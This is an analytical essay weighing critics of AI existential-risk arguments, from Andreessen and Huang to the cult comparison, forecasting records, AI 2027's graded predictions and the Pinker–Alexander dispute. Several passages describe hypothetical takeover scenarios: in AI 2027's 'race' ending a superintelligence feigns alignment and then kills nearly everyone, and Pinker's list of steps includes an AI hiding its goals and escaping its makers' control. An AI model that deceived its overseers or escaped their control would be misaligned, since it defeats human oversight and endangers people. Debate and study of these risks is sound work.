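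Michael Shermer, the founder of Skeptic magazine, told Yudkowsky to stop stoking irrational fears, saying that people are far more likely to die from lightning, bee stings or burning nightwear than from AI. His comparison also rejects much lower estimates of the risk. If the chance of dying by lightning is about 1 in 300,000, even the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction by AI is more than a thousand times higher. Shermer gave no reason for thinking the risk so low, and the number of people AI has killed so far is little evidence of how dangerous a system that doesn't yet exist would be.

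Weiss-Blatt proposed a definition of an AI doomer with seven criteria. By her definition, a doomer makes up scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity, offers no evidence for them, and has consumed too much science fiction. He says that AI's godlike power is a reason to stop it, claims that only he and a chosen few can do so, and wants frightened people to give him money. The last criterion, which she took from the policy analyst Adam Thierer, is that he ignores the costs of his proposals. She applied the label only to people who met all seven, so she excused the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had asked whether worrying about misinformation made him a doomer. She wrote that Yudkowsky and Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, met every criterion.

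A definition like this assumes what it should prove, because it excludes anyone who has evidence. It also fits Yudkowsky badly. He had written a year earlier that humanity, which includes him, was not going to solve alignment. And it is odd to accuse him of ignoring downsides when the main complaint against his essay is that he was willing to accept enormous ones. Weiss-Blatt's list of influential doomers begins with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, although the statement she quotes from him, that AI is "potentially very good, potentially very terrible", does not predict doom.

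### Andreessen's essay

The longest and most influential attack of 2023 came from Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In June 2023, he argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) that AI would make nearly everything better and that lawmakers should ignore people who said it might kill everyone. He said in an interview that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" about AI had reached Washington, as Shin (2023) reported for Fortune in *Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*.

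He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He argues that animals fight to survive because billions of years of evolution prepared them to, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. In his view, AI has no goals because it is not alive, and it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

This is close to LeCun and Zador's point about evolution, and it is a fair reply to anyone who pictures AI turning evil as in films. But Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require AI to come alive or hate anybody. A chess program isn't alive, and it still makes whatever moves lead to winning. His argument depends on whether training could produce a system that pursues some objective just as relentlessly in the wider world, and whether people could stop it. Andreessen assumes the answer when he says that people control AI.

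He then turns to the "true believers", who want restrictions ranging from a ban on AI development to "military airstrikes on datacenters and nuclear war". The passage links to a TIME essay in which Yudkowsky accepted some risk of nuclear war but did not argue for one. It also links to a news report on Hinton's departure from Google. Hinton, whose estimate is 10 to 20 per cent, had proposed nothing of the kind. A reader who doesn't follow the links would think that the whole group wants airstrikes on data centres.

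Andreessen also attributes to these people an argument that Yudkowsky doesn't use. He says they reason that because sceptics "cannot rule out" a catastrophe, society must take precautions that may involve large amounts of violence. Someone who puts the risk at 2 per cent might well argue that catastrophe can't be ruled out, but Yudkowsky argues that it will happen by default. Risking a war is at least consistent with believing that everybody will almost certainly die otherwise, though it would sound mad as a way to prevent a remote possibility. Hardly anyone holds the position Andreessen described, which combines the most drastic policy with the weakest reason for it.

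Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis is a stronger argument. He asks what would prove the pessimists wrong, and how anyone would know that AI was getting close to the danger zone. Yudkowsky's central prediction can't be tested safely, because the test is the disaster itself, and even his forecast about lesser AIs could be proved wrong only if they killed a million people. This is a good reason to distrust very high confidence in doom, and an equally good reason to distrust Andreessen's confidence that no machine will ever have goals of its own, since he doesn't say what would change his mind either.

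Most of the rest of Andreessen's argument is about motives. He borrows terms from the history of alcohol prohibition to divide the people who want to regulate AI into "Baptists", who sincerely fear disaster, and "Bootleggers", who expect regulation to protect them from competitors. He suggests that some scientists warn about AI to claim credit for the importance of their work, and that professional safety researchers "are paid to be doomers". The same reasoning would apply to Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI and so has a financial reason to be optimistic about it.

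Finally, he writes that AI risk has become a cult, with all the hallmarks of millenarianism, the belief that the present world will soon end or be transformed in one sweeping event. He quotes a definition from Wikipedia and inserts AI bans and airstrikes in brackets where they seem to fit. He takes the extremity of the near-certain statements as a sign that the people making them have no special knowledge and have "whipped themselves into a frenzy", and he concludes that their extreme beliefs should not determine "the future of laws and society". That conclusion affects more than the people he describes, because someone with a p(doom) of 10 per cent and no interest in airstrikes may want some of the same laws. He also calls people doomers when they worry about hate speech or about losing their jobs.

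The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who published an annotated copy of Andreessen's essay, sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone. But he objected that Yudkowsky is "about as out-there as you can get" and that Andreessen had presented such extreme views as the general position of AI's critics. He added that accusing people of being in a cult does not show whether AI will kill them. Jacobs went too far in saying that Andreessen has no rational response at all, because Andreessen does make a rational argument about evolution.

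### Doom as advertising

Some critics distrust the AI companies as much as Yudkowsky does, but think predictions of doom help those companies. Techdirt's article quotes the journalist Brian Merchant, who argued that OpenAI had no reason to fear scaring customers away, because it was selling fearsome power. *The AGI Mythology*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, likewise holds that enthusiasts and "fearmongering" about existential risk both support a picture of AI as supremely capable. Its evidence includes OpenAI's 2015 founding announcement, in which the company said the possible benefits and damage from human-level AI were equally hard to imagine.

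Nobody in these examples says that doom is nearly certain. The argument is about companies that describe their own products as possibly wonderful and possibly catastrophic, and it may well explain why executives talk that way. It explains Yudkowsky's warnings much less well, since he wants governments to ban the products. A warning can also be correct even if it helps a company's sales.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender have a more substantial reason for dismissing doom. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper they co-wrote, described language models as systems that stitch together likely sequences of words without understanding them. When the Future of Life Institute's letter appeared in March 2023, they and their co-authors replied that regulators should deal with the harm companies already cause, such as the exploitation of workers, rather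 than an imagined apocalypse. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna developed this argument in their 2025 book *The AI Con*, which treats boosters and doomers as believers in the same hype.

Gebru, Bender and Hanna deny that the companies are anywhere near building superintelligence, so they have little need to dispute what it would do. Their disagreement is reasoned, and it would apply to a 10 per cent estimate as much as to a 99 per cent one. But it depends on a judgement about what AI can become, and anyone who formed that judgement in 2023 ought to revisit it after more than three years of rapid progress. Their point about present harm holds whether or not that judgement is right.

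Émile Torres, a philosopher who once believed much of what they now attack, does not think the danger is imaginary. Torres and Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for overlapping movements that include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They blame these movements for the race to build superhuman AI. In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, Torres (2026) calls them "dangerous ideologies driving current efforts to build a Digital God".

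Torres recalls reading in about 2006 that the futurist Ray Kurzweil gave humanity only a "better than even chance" of getting through its pivotal century of technology. Torres first thought that perhaps nobody should develop such technologies, but Kurzweil's books then persuaded Torres that their arrival was inevitable, a view Torres has since given up. So Torres traces the fear of doom and the wish to build superintelligence to the same ideology. Torres still wants politicians to deal urgently with what the same article calls "the out-of-control AI race", so citing Torres as proof that AI is harmless misreads the argument.

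### The reaction to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 after months of high expectations, and many users were disappointed. On 9 August, two days after the release, David Sacks, then the White House special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025).

Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), a post on an economics blog, reprinted Sacks's statement with approval. Sacks said that the doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading AI model improves itself, leaves its rivals far behind and quickly becomes a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he wrote, the leading models performed about equally well, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were developing different strengths. He expected five strong American companies and cheap open-source models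 to prevent any one system or government from gaining total control. He added that AI was still "at zero" in setting its own objectives, and that people had to prompt it and check its work.

Sacks gave evidence for his view and admitted that the situation could change, so his post was a reasoned argument rather than ridicule. But he was arguing against a forecast of how AI would develop, and he mentioned no estimate of p(doom). He also grouped predictions of mass unemployment with predictions of godlike machines, though many people believe only one of them. Fortune (2025) presented his post largely as good news for the economy.

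Close competition between AI companies is also weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because he had already assumed in 2022 that if the leading companies held back, another would soon catch up. Evidence that no single laboratory is far ahead makes one kind of disaster less likely, where a lone leader takes over before anyone else can react. It does not show what happens when several companies can all build something that none of them can control.

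Sriram Krishnan, another White House official, went further, writing that the notion of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was "now effectively proven wrong". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI about as capable and flexible as a human expert. Mowshowitz (2025), in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress*, replied that GPT-5 roughly matched the existing trend, and that almost nobody's central forecast had AGI arriving by 2025. He compared Krishnan to someone who hears a warning in 1906 that a great war is becoming more likely, and announces in 1911 that the danger has passed. He conceded that Krishnan would have a point if "imminent" meant within six months or a year, and that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had been plainly wrong to predict in March 2025 that AI would write 90 per cent of code within three to six months.

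Krishnan's claim was about when AGI would arrive, which is a separate question from p(doom). Two people could both put the risk at 15 per cent while one expects AGI in 2028 and the other in 2045. Yudkowsky had given no firm date, so a disappointing product in 2025 hardly contradicted his forecast. Krishnan promised to write about the subject separately, and Mowshowitz complained that the only reason given so far was GPT-5.

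The reaction may have mattered politically even though it did not change the argument about doom. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* warned that policymakers would now believe AI was slowing down and feel less urgency to prepare for more powerful systems, even though progress was still fast. Any slowdown they expected did not last. In July 2026, Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* described the same administration as treating some of the most advanced systems as a national-security risk.

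### Jensen Huang's complaints

Huang returned to the subject repeatedly in 2026, and his tone hardened. In January he told No Priors, a technology podcast, that "very well respected people" had done a lot of damage with a "doomer narrative" and a "science fiction narrative". He asked what chief executives and people with PhDs hoped to gain by describing the end of the world to governments, and suggested that the aim might be regulations that would "suffocate startups". When a host asked whether he meant that companies were using regulation to keep out competitors, he said he did not know. PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensun Huang critiques 'well respected people'* reported that he also granted that many "very sensible things" were being said. According to TechSpot, he thought it "too simplistic" to dismiss either the optimists or the pessimists entirely.

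In March, Nvidia's Jensen Huang still distinguished warning people from scaring them. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia's Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026) quoted him as saying, "Warning is good, scaring is less good." By the start of May he was calling it "ridiculous" to frighten people with talk of an existential threat, and he blamed chief executives who develop a "God complex" and come to believe they know everything. His reasons, which Ma (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'*, were nearly all about employment. He said that AI had created more than half a million jobs, that writing code is only one task in an engineer's job, and that the world needs far more code than people have written. All of these claims could be true even if extinction were a serious risk.

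He explained his views on safety more fully in another interview that month, in the Milken Institute's *Leading in the Age of AI* (2026). He said that making AI safe is the industry's responsibility and that much of the necessary technology has yet to be invented. He compared this to making aircraft safe, which engineers do with backup systems and a variety of sensors. The interviewer, Becky Quick, objected that an aeroplane can't decide to fly itself into the ground. Huang pointed to guardrails, the restrictions that keep chatbots from doing harmful things. He said that these had become much better in two years because companies fix the failures that users discover, and that there is no substitute for trying a product in the market. He also wanted countries to agree not to use AI against one another, as they have done with chemical and nuclear technology.

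This is the closest Huang comes to answering Yudkowsky, though he doesn't mention him. Huang expects AI to remain a technology in which engineers learn from each failure how to prevent the next. Yudkowsky denies that this is possible for any system able to overpower people. Quick asked directly about that difference, but Huang replied about chatbots and did not address it. Huang is also calm because he thinks systems that powerful are very far away. In January he said that a "God AI" might arrive someday, perhaps on a "biblical" or "galactic" timescale, and that no company was close to one.

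In July, Jensen Huang told Axios (*Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*, 2026) that it was "complete nonsense" that AI "is going to be the end of humanity" or that it would destroy half of American jobs. He urged policymakers to listen to more than "one or two" chief executives, and said that some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage". If a financial interest discredits warnings about AI, it should also discredit Huang's reassurances. His company, Nvidia, sells the chips on which most AI runs, and his friendly relations with the Trump administration have coincided with permission to resume exporting some of them to China.

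Huang named nobody, but Ma noted that Amodei had said AI *could* eliminate about half of *entry-level white-collar* jobs. If that was the forecast Huang had in mind in July, he had turned a possibility into a certainty and extended it to the whole workforce. Similarly, his denial that AI "is going to" end humanity contradicts only people like Yudkowsky, because somebody who puts p(doom) at 10 per cent also believes that AI will probably not do so. To dispute that estimate, Huang would have to explain why the chance is much lower. When Joe Rogan asked him on a podcast about Elon Musk's estimate of a 20 per cent chance that AI could destroy humanity, Huang did not answer directly, according to TechSpot. He said that the change to a world with advanced AI would be much less disruptive than many people predict.

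## Is the comparison with doomsday cults and failed forecasts sound?

Scholars of religion had compared stories about AI to the Book of Revelation long before Andreessen's essay described fear of AI as a kind of millenarianism. Dario Amodei, who takes the risk seriously, has also complained of "quasi-religious" thinking among doomers. The likeness is real and gives some reason to distrust people who are nearly certain of doom, but it is weak evidence about AI itself. Critics usually go on to cite the long record of failed doomsday forecasts, which counts much more against confident predictions of a date than against an estimate that the chance of doom is 10 per cent.

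### What AI doom shares with millenarian movements

In his 2008 article "Apocalyptic AI", Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued that futurists such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil make almost exactly the same promises in their popular books as those found in Jewish and Christian apocalypses. These futurists find the world and the human body badly flawed, expect a sudden transformation fairly soon, and look forward to a perfect world where people live on in better bodies or as software.

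In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Thelot (2026) extends the comparison to the doomers. Thelot finds six stages in most millenarian stories: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue by a higher power, and utopia. In the AI version, the trials are lost jobs and social upheaval, and the threat to survival is a misaligned superintelligence. The rescuer is the researcher who solves alignment, after which an aligned superintelligence brings abundance and frees people from their bodies.

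Critics could support the comparison with doomsday cults by pointing to the near-certain group. Yudkowsky expects doom within the lifetimes of most people now alive. He sees almost no possible outcome between ruin and salvation, and he has told an interviewer that an aligned superintelligence is humanity's only way to colonise the galaxies. People who share his view often belong to a small community with its own forum, vocabulary and founding texts, many of which he wrote. In 2019 the anthropologist Beth Singler, who did fieldwork among transhumanists and groups interested in superintelligence, described both "existential hope" and "existential despair" among them.

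Yet the pattern fits people who want to build superintelligence better than people who want to stop them. Geraci's subjects were optimists. In Thelot's account, the prophecy is that AI will free humans from their mortal bodies, and the cataclysm is "not only inevitable but necessary" for paradise to arrive. MIRI's researchers believe nearly the reverse. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), the institute's introduction to the subject, lists among its key points that an aggressive enough policy response can avert catastrophe. The followers of William Miller, an American preacher who expected Christ to return in 1844, did not think government could prevent the event they predicted. MIRI's researchers also set no date. They would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

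Yudkowsky's forecast also has no chosen few who are saved. Thelot asks who gets saved and answers that it will be an elite able to afford the technology. That is a fair question to put to people who hope to upload their minds, but Yudkowsky predicts that everyone will die, including him. A critic could reply that believers still enjoy being among the few who knew. That may be true of some of them, but it is a much smaller reward than eternal life.

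It is harder to say whether the community is closed. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) says the audience at a book event laughed when he asked why existential-risk activists have so little to do with the people protesting against data centres. He accepts that the activists are sincere but thinks hardly anyone outside their small circle takes them very seriously.

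That may be a fair description of near-certainty, but lesser degrees of worry have spread much further. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026) points out that over half of the researchers in the 2024 round of ESPAI gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and that most of them were academics with no company affiliation. Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried to be. Climate change had always worried him more, and he did not share the alarm of the institute's founder, the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman. Wide disagreement would also be unusual in a cult, and even the existential-risk professionals polled in February 2026 disagreed enormously about the odds.

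The bigger problem is that Thelot's six stages would fit a true warning just as well. Thelot's own example of a secular rescue is scientists working out at the last moment how to divert an asteroid. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, they would issue a warning, frightened people would suffer upheaval, and everyone would hope for rescue by a small group of experts, yet the danger would be real. Thelot concludes that the warnings about AI matter less for policy and are more interesting as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties", but that would follow only if the stages fit false alarms but not true warnings.

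### How far the resemblance should lower an estimate

A resemblance can still be evidence. Suppose a person thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger from AI is real, and then learns that some people are nearly certain of doom. Suppose also that such people are twice as likely to exist if the danger is unreal, perhaps because an imaginary danger gives fantasies more room to grow. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

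p(real, given the advocates) = (0.10 × 1) / (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 2) = 0.10 / 1.90 ≈ 5%

If near-certain advocates are about twice as likely to exist when the danger is unreal as when it is real, their existence lowers a 10 per cent estimate of the risk to a little over 5 per cent. To lower it to 0.1 per cent, they would have to be 111 times as likely, and nobody has offered evidence for a ratio anywhere near that.

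Even a ratio of two may favour the critics too much. People have announced the end of the world in almost every century, so a technology as strange as AI would probably attract some near-certain advocates of doom whether or not it was dangerous. In that case the ratio is close to one, and the existence of these advocates is almost no evidence. A real danger would also frighten some of the people who understood it best, which could make such advocates more likely to exist when the danger is real. If they are one and a half times as likely, the estimate should rise from 10 per cent to about 14 per cent.

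How the person arrived at 10 per cent matters more. If they simply trusted Yudkowsky, they have good reason to cut the estimate sharply on learning that his community rewards alarm, but much less reason to lower it if they worked through the argument about training and goals.

### The record of failed forecasts

Predictions of the end of the world have a terrible record. Thelot cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the apocalypse, most of them religious. Miller's followers expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. The American radio preacher Harold Camping announced Judgement Day for 21 May 2011 and, when that day passed, moved the end of the world to October. Scientists have wrongly predicted catastrophe too. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anybody did.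 There were severe famines in that decade, but nothing on that scale, and the world's population has more than doubled since the book was published.

Yudkowsky's own forecasting record starts badly. In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, collected some of Yudkowsky's early forecasts. In 1999 Yudkowsky, then about 20, thought that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and by default cause human extinction. In 2001 he thought that his small institute could build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. He has long since disowned much of what he believed then, and he has done better more recently. In 2022 he gave at least a 16 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Paul Christiano gave 8 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, though a single result is only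 weak evidence in his favour.

If something has happened s times in n trials, and nothing else is known about it, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that it happens next time at (s + 1) / (n + 2). By this rule, after 50 failed doomsday forecasts and no successes, the chance that the next one is right is 1 in 52, or about 2 per cent. After 200 failures, it is 1 in 202, or about 0.5 per cent.

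The rule behind those figures only works if the cases are alike. Camping calculated his date from the Bible, Ehrlich reasoned from birth rates and harvests, and Yudkowsky reasons from how developers train AI. Errors about scripture don't seem to reveal anything about machine learning. If a sceptic could find only three past forecasts that resembled the one about AI, and all three had failed, Laplace's rule would give the AI forecast a 1 in 5 chance of being right. The result therefore depends mostly on the choice of reference class, the group of past cases to which someone compares the new one, and people can usually find a class that gives the answer they already wanted.

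Extinction forecasts also differ from others because nobody would survive to record a correct one. People would therefore see an unbroken run of failed forecasts whether the world was safe or they had been lucky so far in a dangerous one.

Critics can reasonably reply that although nobody would survive to confirm a forecast of extinction, people can check the steps that are supposed to come before it. Ehrlich named a decade and a mechanism, and both turned out to be wrong. Yudkowsky's forecast about nanotechnology also turned out to be wrong, at a much earlier stage than extinction. This record is good evidence that people who say confidently how and when the world will end tend to be wrong about the steps that come first. It weakens near-certain estimates most, because somebody who puts doom at 99 per cent has to be sure of the mechanism, while somebody at 10 per cent needs only to think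 that it, or some other mechanism, could work.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that critics struggle to identify the argument for AI doom because no single text sets out what the AI safety community believes. They have an obvious interest in the answer, since their company, Mechanize, builds AI, and they say people tell them their work will destroy the world. Their complaint is also weaker than it was, given MIRI's introduction and the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, both from 2025. But they are right, as Andreessen was, to want predictions that events could test.

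Gold (2026) adds in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that a percentage from a safety researcher sounds more expert than it is. That is equally true of a sceptic's confident estimate of 0.01 per cent.

Forecasts of AI progress are an alternative reference class, and most recent ones underestimated how fast AI would improve. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, though not by much. Something they expected in six months typically took between six and 18 months. Todd has argued for years that human-level AI may come soon, so he might welcome this result, but he found that his own forecasts from March 2025 were also too slow.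 These results don't bear on whether advanced AI would kill anyone, but they do suggest that Ehrlich's forecasts are the wrong precedent for dismissing forecasts of *when* powerful AI will arrive.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best test case is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes the following few years month by month, with figures that readers could later check. It has two endings, and things turn out better in the "slowdown" ending. In the "race" ending, a superintelligence waits until people believe that alignment is solved, then kills nearly everyone in mid-2030 with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones.

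Many readers took the title as a prediction that AI would end the world in 2027, which the authors could have expected because the title names the year. In November 2025 they added a note saying that they did not know when anyone would build AGI, that 2027 had been their most likely single year, and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can come before the median. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and smaller chances in each of many later years. 2027 would then be the most likely year, even though AGI would probably arrive after 2028.

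In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the 2025 predictions in *AI 2027*, which they had co-written. They concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the quantitative predictions was at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

| Predicted for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by the middle of the year | The best score was 74.5%, up from 72% |
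| A leading AI company with revenue of $18 billion a year | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| A leading AI company worth $500 billion by June | OpenAI reached this in October |
| AI agents that impress in demonstrations but are unreliable and not widely used | Largely right, by the authors' own marking |

Lifland and Kokotajlo marked their own predictions, which is a reason for some suspicion, but they seem to have been fairly strict. Counting every prediction equally would have given a pace of 75 per cent, but they chose a method that gave a lower figure. They also admitted that a graph they had shared in 2025 contained an error. The length of programming tasks that AI can handle was growing at 104 per cent of the pace implied by their original model, but at only 66 per cent of the pace shown on that graph. By July 2026, with more data, they had raised the overall figure to about 75 per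 cent.

At the start of 2026, AI 2027 looked like a forecast that was roughly right about direction but too fast. Kokotajlo's median for the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off its software engineers than stop using AI to write software, was late 2029. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved it earlier, to the middle of 2028, partly because they now thought the length of task AI could manage was doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered the requirement from handling three-year programming tasks to handling one-year tasks, because a new model had impressed him. A sceptic might reasonably object to that second change, since it rests on one person's judgement.

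In August the dates moved only slightly. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted "huge weaknesses" in their method, including that nobody knows what length of task corresponds to an automated coder, and added other ways of estimating the date.

The largest revision came on 10 November. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means an AI so good that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo,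 the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50 per cent.

Their own forecasting model had done badly. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at under 4 per cent. They acknowledged this and tried to work out why the model had failed, but reached no firm conclusions.

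The day after this update, Wennerberg wrote that the "prophets of doom" had changed their timelines, treating the change like another of Camping's revised dates. But Camping moved his date because it had passed, while Kokotajlo and his colleagues moved theirs when it was still in the future, first later and then earlier, and gave reasons that others could check. Krishnan had dismissed imminent AGI in August 2025, and his view now looks much less accurate than their forecasts.

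The November date could still be wrong. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, a very wide range, and the estimate was for a single company. Lifland and colleagues also published in a hurry and warned of possible errors. But others have moved in the same direction. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. He also reports that Christiano, whom Yudkowsky once named as his most coherent opponent, thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to 12 months and wants a pause. Mowshowitz also lists many people who remain sceptical.

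These checks cover only half of AI 2027. It has done reasonably well on how fast AI would improve, but nothing that happened in 2025 or 2026 could confirm or refute the claim that a superintelligence would pretend to be aligned and then kill everybody. A good record on the early chapters makes its authors more credible as forecasters of technology, but it is much weaker evidence for the ending.

### Pinker against Alexander

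Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, spent the autumn of 2026 arguing in public with Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who had doubted stories of AI doom since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Pinker had once called worry about AI a "21st-century version of the Y2K bug". *Enlightened Concerns of Tomorrow* criticised the comparison. The Y2K bug, a fault in how old software stored dates, did little damage when the year 2000 arrived, but programmers had spent years fixing it, which makes it an awkward example of a false alarm.

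On 20 September Alexander told Pinker on X that Pinker had done "enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined six days later. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) explained that he thinks formal debates reward clever put-downs and reduce complicated questions to two options. He apologised for any offence but still called most doom scenarios preposterous, starting with the "paperclip maximiser", a hypothetical AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agreed that debates are a poor way to find the truth, and wrote that he had proposed one because he thought Pinker's public writing on AI had been dishonourable.

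Pinker and Alexander quarrelled about manners, but they also had a serious disagreement about intelligence. Pinker thinks that doomers treat it as a single quantity that runs from animals through clever humans to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can only learn about the world by observing it and running experiments. Alexander replied that his argument doesn't need such a strong assumption. It needs only that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that some later model will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will pass humans. He cited research that finds a general factor of ability in rats and other animals, meaning that individuals or species that are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. He sees the same pattern in AI models, since newer ones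 have improved at translation, poetry and forecasting together.

Alexander also reviewed Pinker's own record. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome GPT-3's simple reasoning errors. In 2023, when chatbots could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, he said he doubted AI would improve exponentially. Alexander noted that by October 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Anyone who thinks Ehrlich's failures should count against doomers should also count these doubts against Pinker.

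Alexander is much more convincing than Pinker on whether AI can surpass people. But Pinker's point about experiments still holds, and it affects how confident anyone should be about what happens next. A mind can be far better than any human at mathematics and still need months of laboratory work to find out whether a new pathogen spreads. Yudkowsky has imagined a superintelligence that emails DNA sequences to a laboratory and gets working nanotechnology back. The more trial and error such a plan needs, the more chances people have to notice it.

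Pinker's other main argument is that the case for AI doom depends on a long chain of assumptions. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quoted an early version, in which he accused people worried about AI of "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 23 November 2026) developed the argument by listing what has to happen before AI kills everyone. Somebody must build a superhuman AI, which must form a goal that involves killing every human. It must hide this goal from its makers and escape their control, get the physical means to kill over eight billion scattered people, overcome resistance from governments, armies and other AIs, and carry out the plan without a serious mistake. Alexander has put the risk of extinction between one in five and one in three. Pinker pointed out that for six steps to multiply to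 30 per cent, each would need a probability of about 82 per cent (0.82⁶ ≈ 0.30).

His arithmetic is right, but the steps are not equally doubtful. Once an AI is much more capable than people and aims to eliminate them, hiding its intentions and overcoming resistance become much easier. Someone who gave 60 per cent to each of the first two steps and 95 per cent to each of the other four would also arrive at about 29 per cent. P(doom) in the broad sense doesn't require the AI to kill everyone, including people on submarines, since permanent loss of control is enough.

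People who worry about AI have also multiplied probabilities in this way. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the route to an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six steps, gave them probabilities from 40 to 95 per cent, and got about 5 per cent, which he later raised to more than 10. Soares objected that this method produces figures that are too low, because disaster can come by several routes and survival also needs many things to go right. The objection is reasonable, but multiplying the probabilities is still a useful check. Pinker's argument counts much more against Yudkowsky than against Alexander, because reaching 95 per cent by this method would require a probability of over 99 per cent for each of the six steps.

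Pinker also got a date wrong. He wrote that Alexander had given no dates for extinction, but that the authors thought 2027, then about six weeks away, was the most likely year. They thought it was the most likely year for AGI, and in the ending Pinker had just quoted, people die in mid-2030.

Pinker has two older arguments that bear on the exchange. In one, printed in Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), he complained about a "two-step" in which people imagine a powerful technology without safeguards and then announce that it needs them. He wrote that engineers would obviously add safeguards, and that even his food processor has one. This works well against the paperclip machine, which nobody would build on purpose. But Pinker's comparison assumes that somebody knows how to make the safeguards for AI, which Yudkowsky denies.

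Pinker has also warned that constant talk of doom makes people fatalistic. He cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought their way of life would probably end within a century agreed that people should focus on looking after themselves and their loved ones. The survey cannot show which belief came first, and a true warning may also be depressing.

Alexander and Pinker disagree less than their tone suggests. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical verdict on their exchange, observes that both consider AI dangerous, want governments to regulate it and oppose a ban. Robbins gives Pinker a point for calling Alexander's percentages "moods with decimal points". But Pinker needs a probability too, since calling a scenario preposterous means judging it very unlikely.

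### Sempere's case against very high estimates

The professional forecaster Nuño Sempere's criticism is more useful than the comparison with cults, because it explains how intelligent and sincere people could overestimate the risk. In January 2023 he wrote that he still considered AI an important existential risk, but that probabilities of 70 or 80 per cent or more for a catastrophe within our lifetimes were probably wrong.

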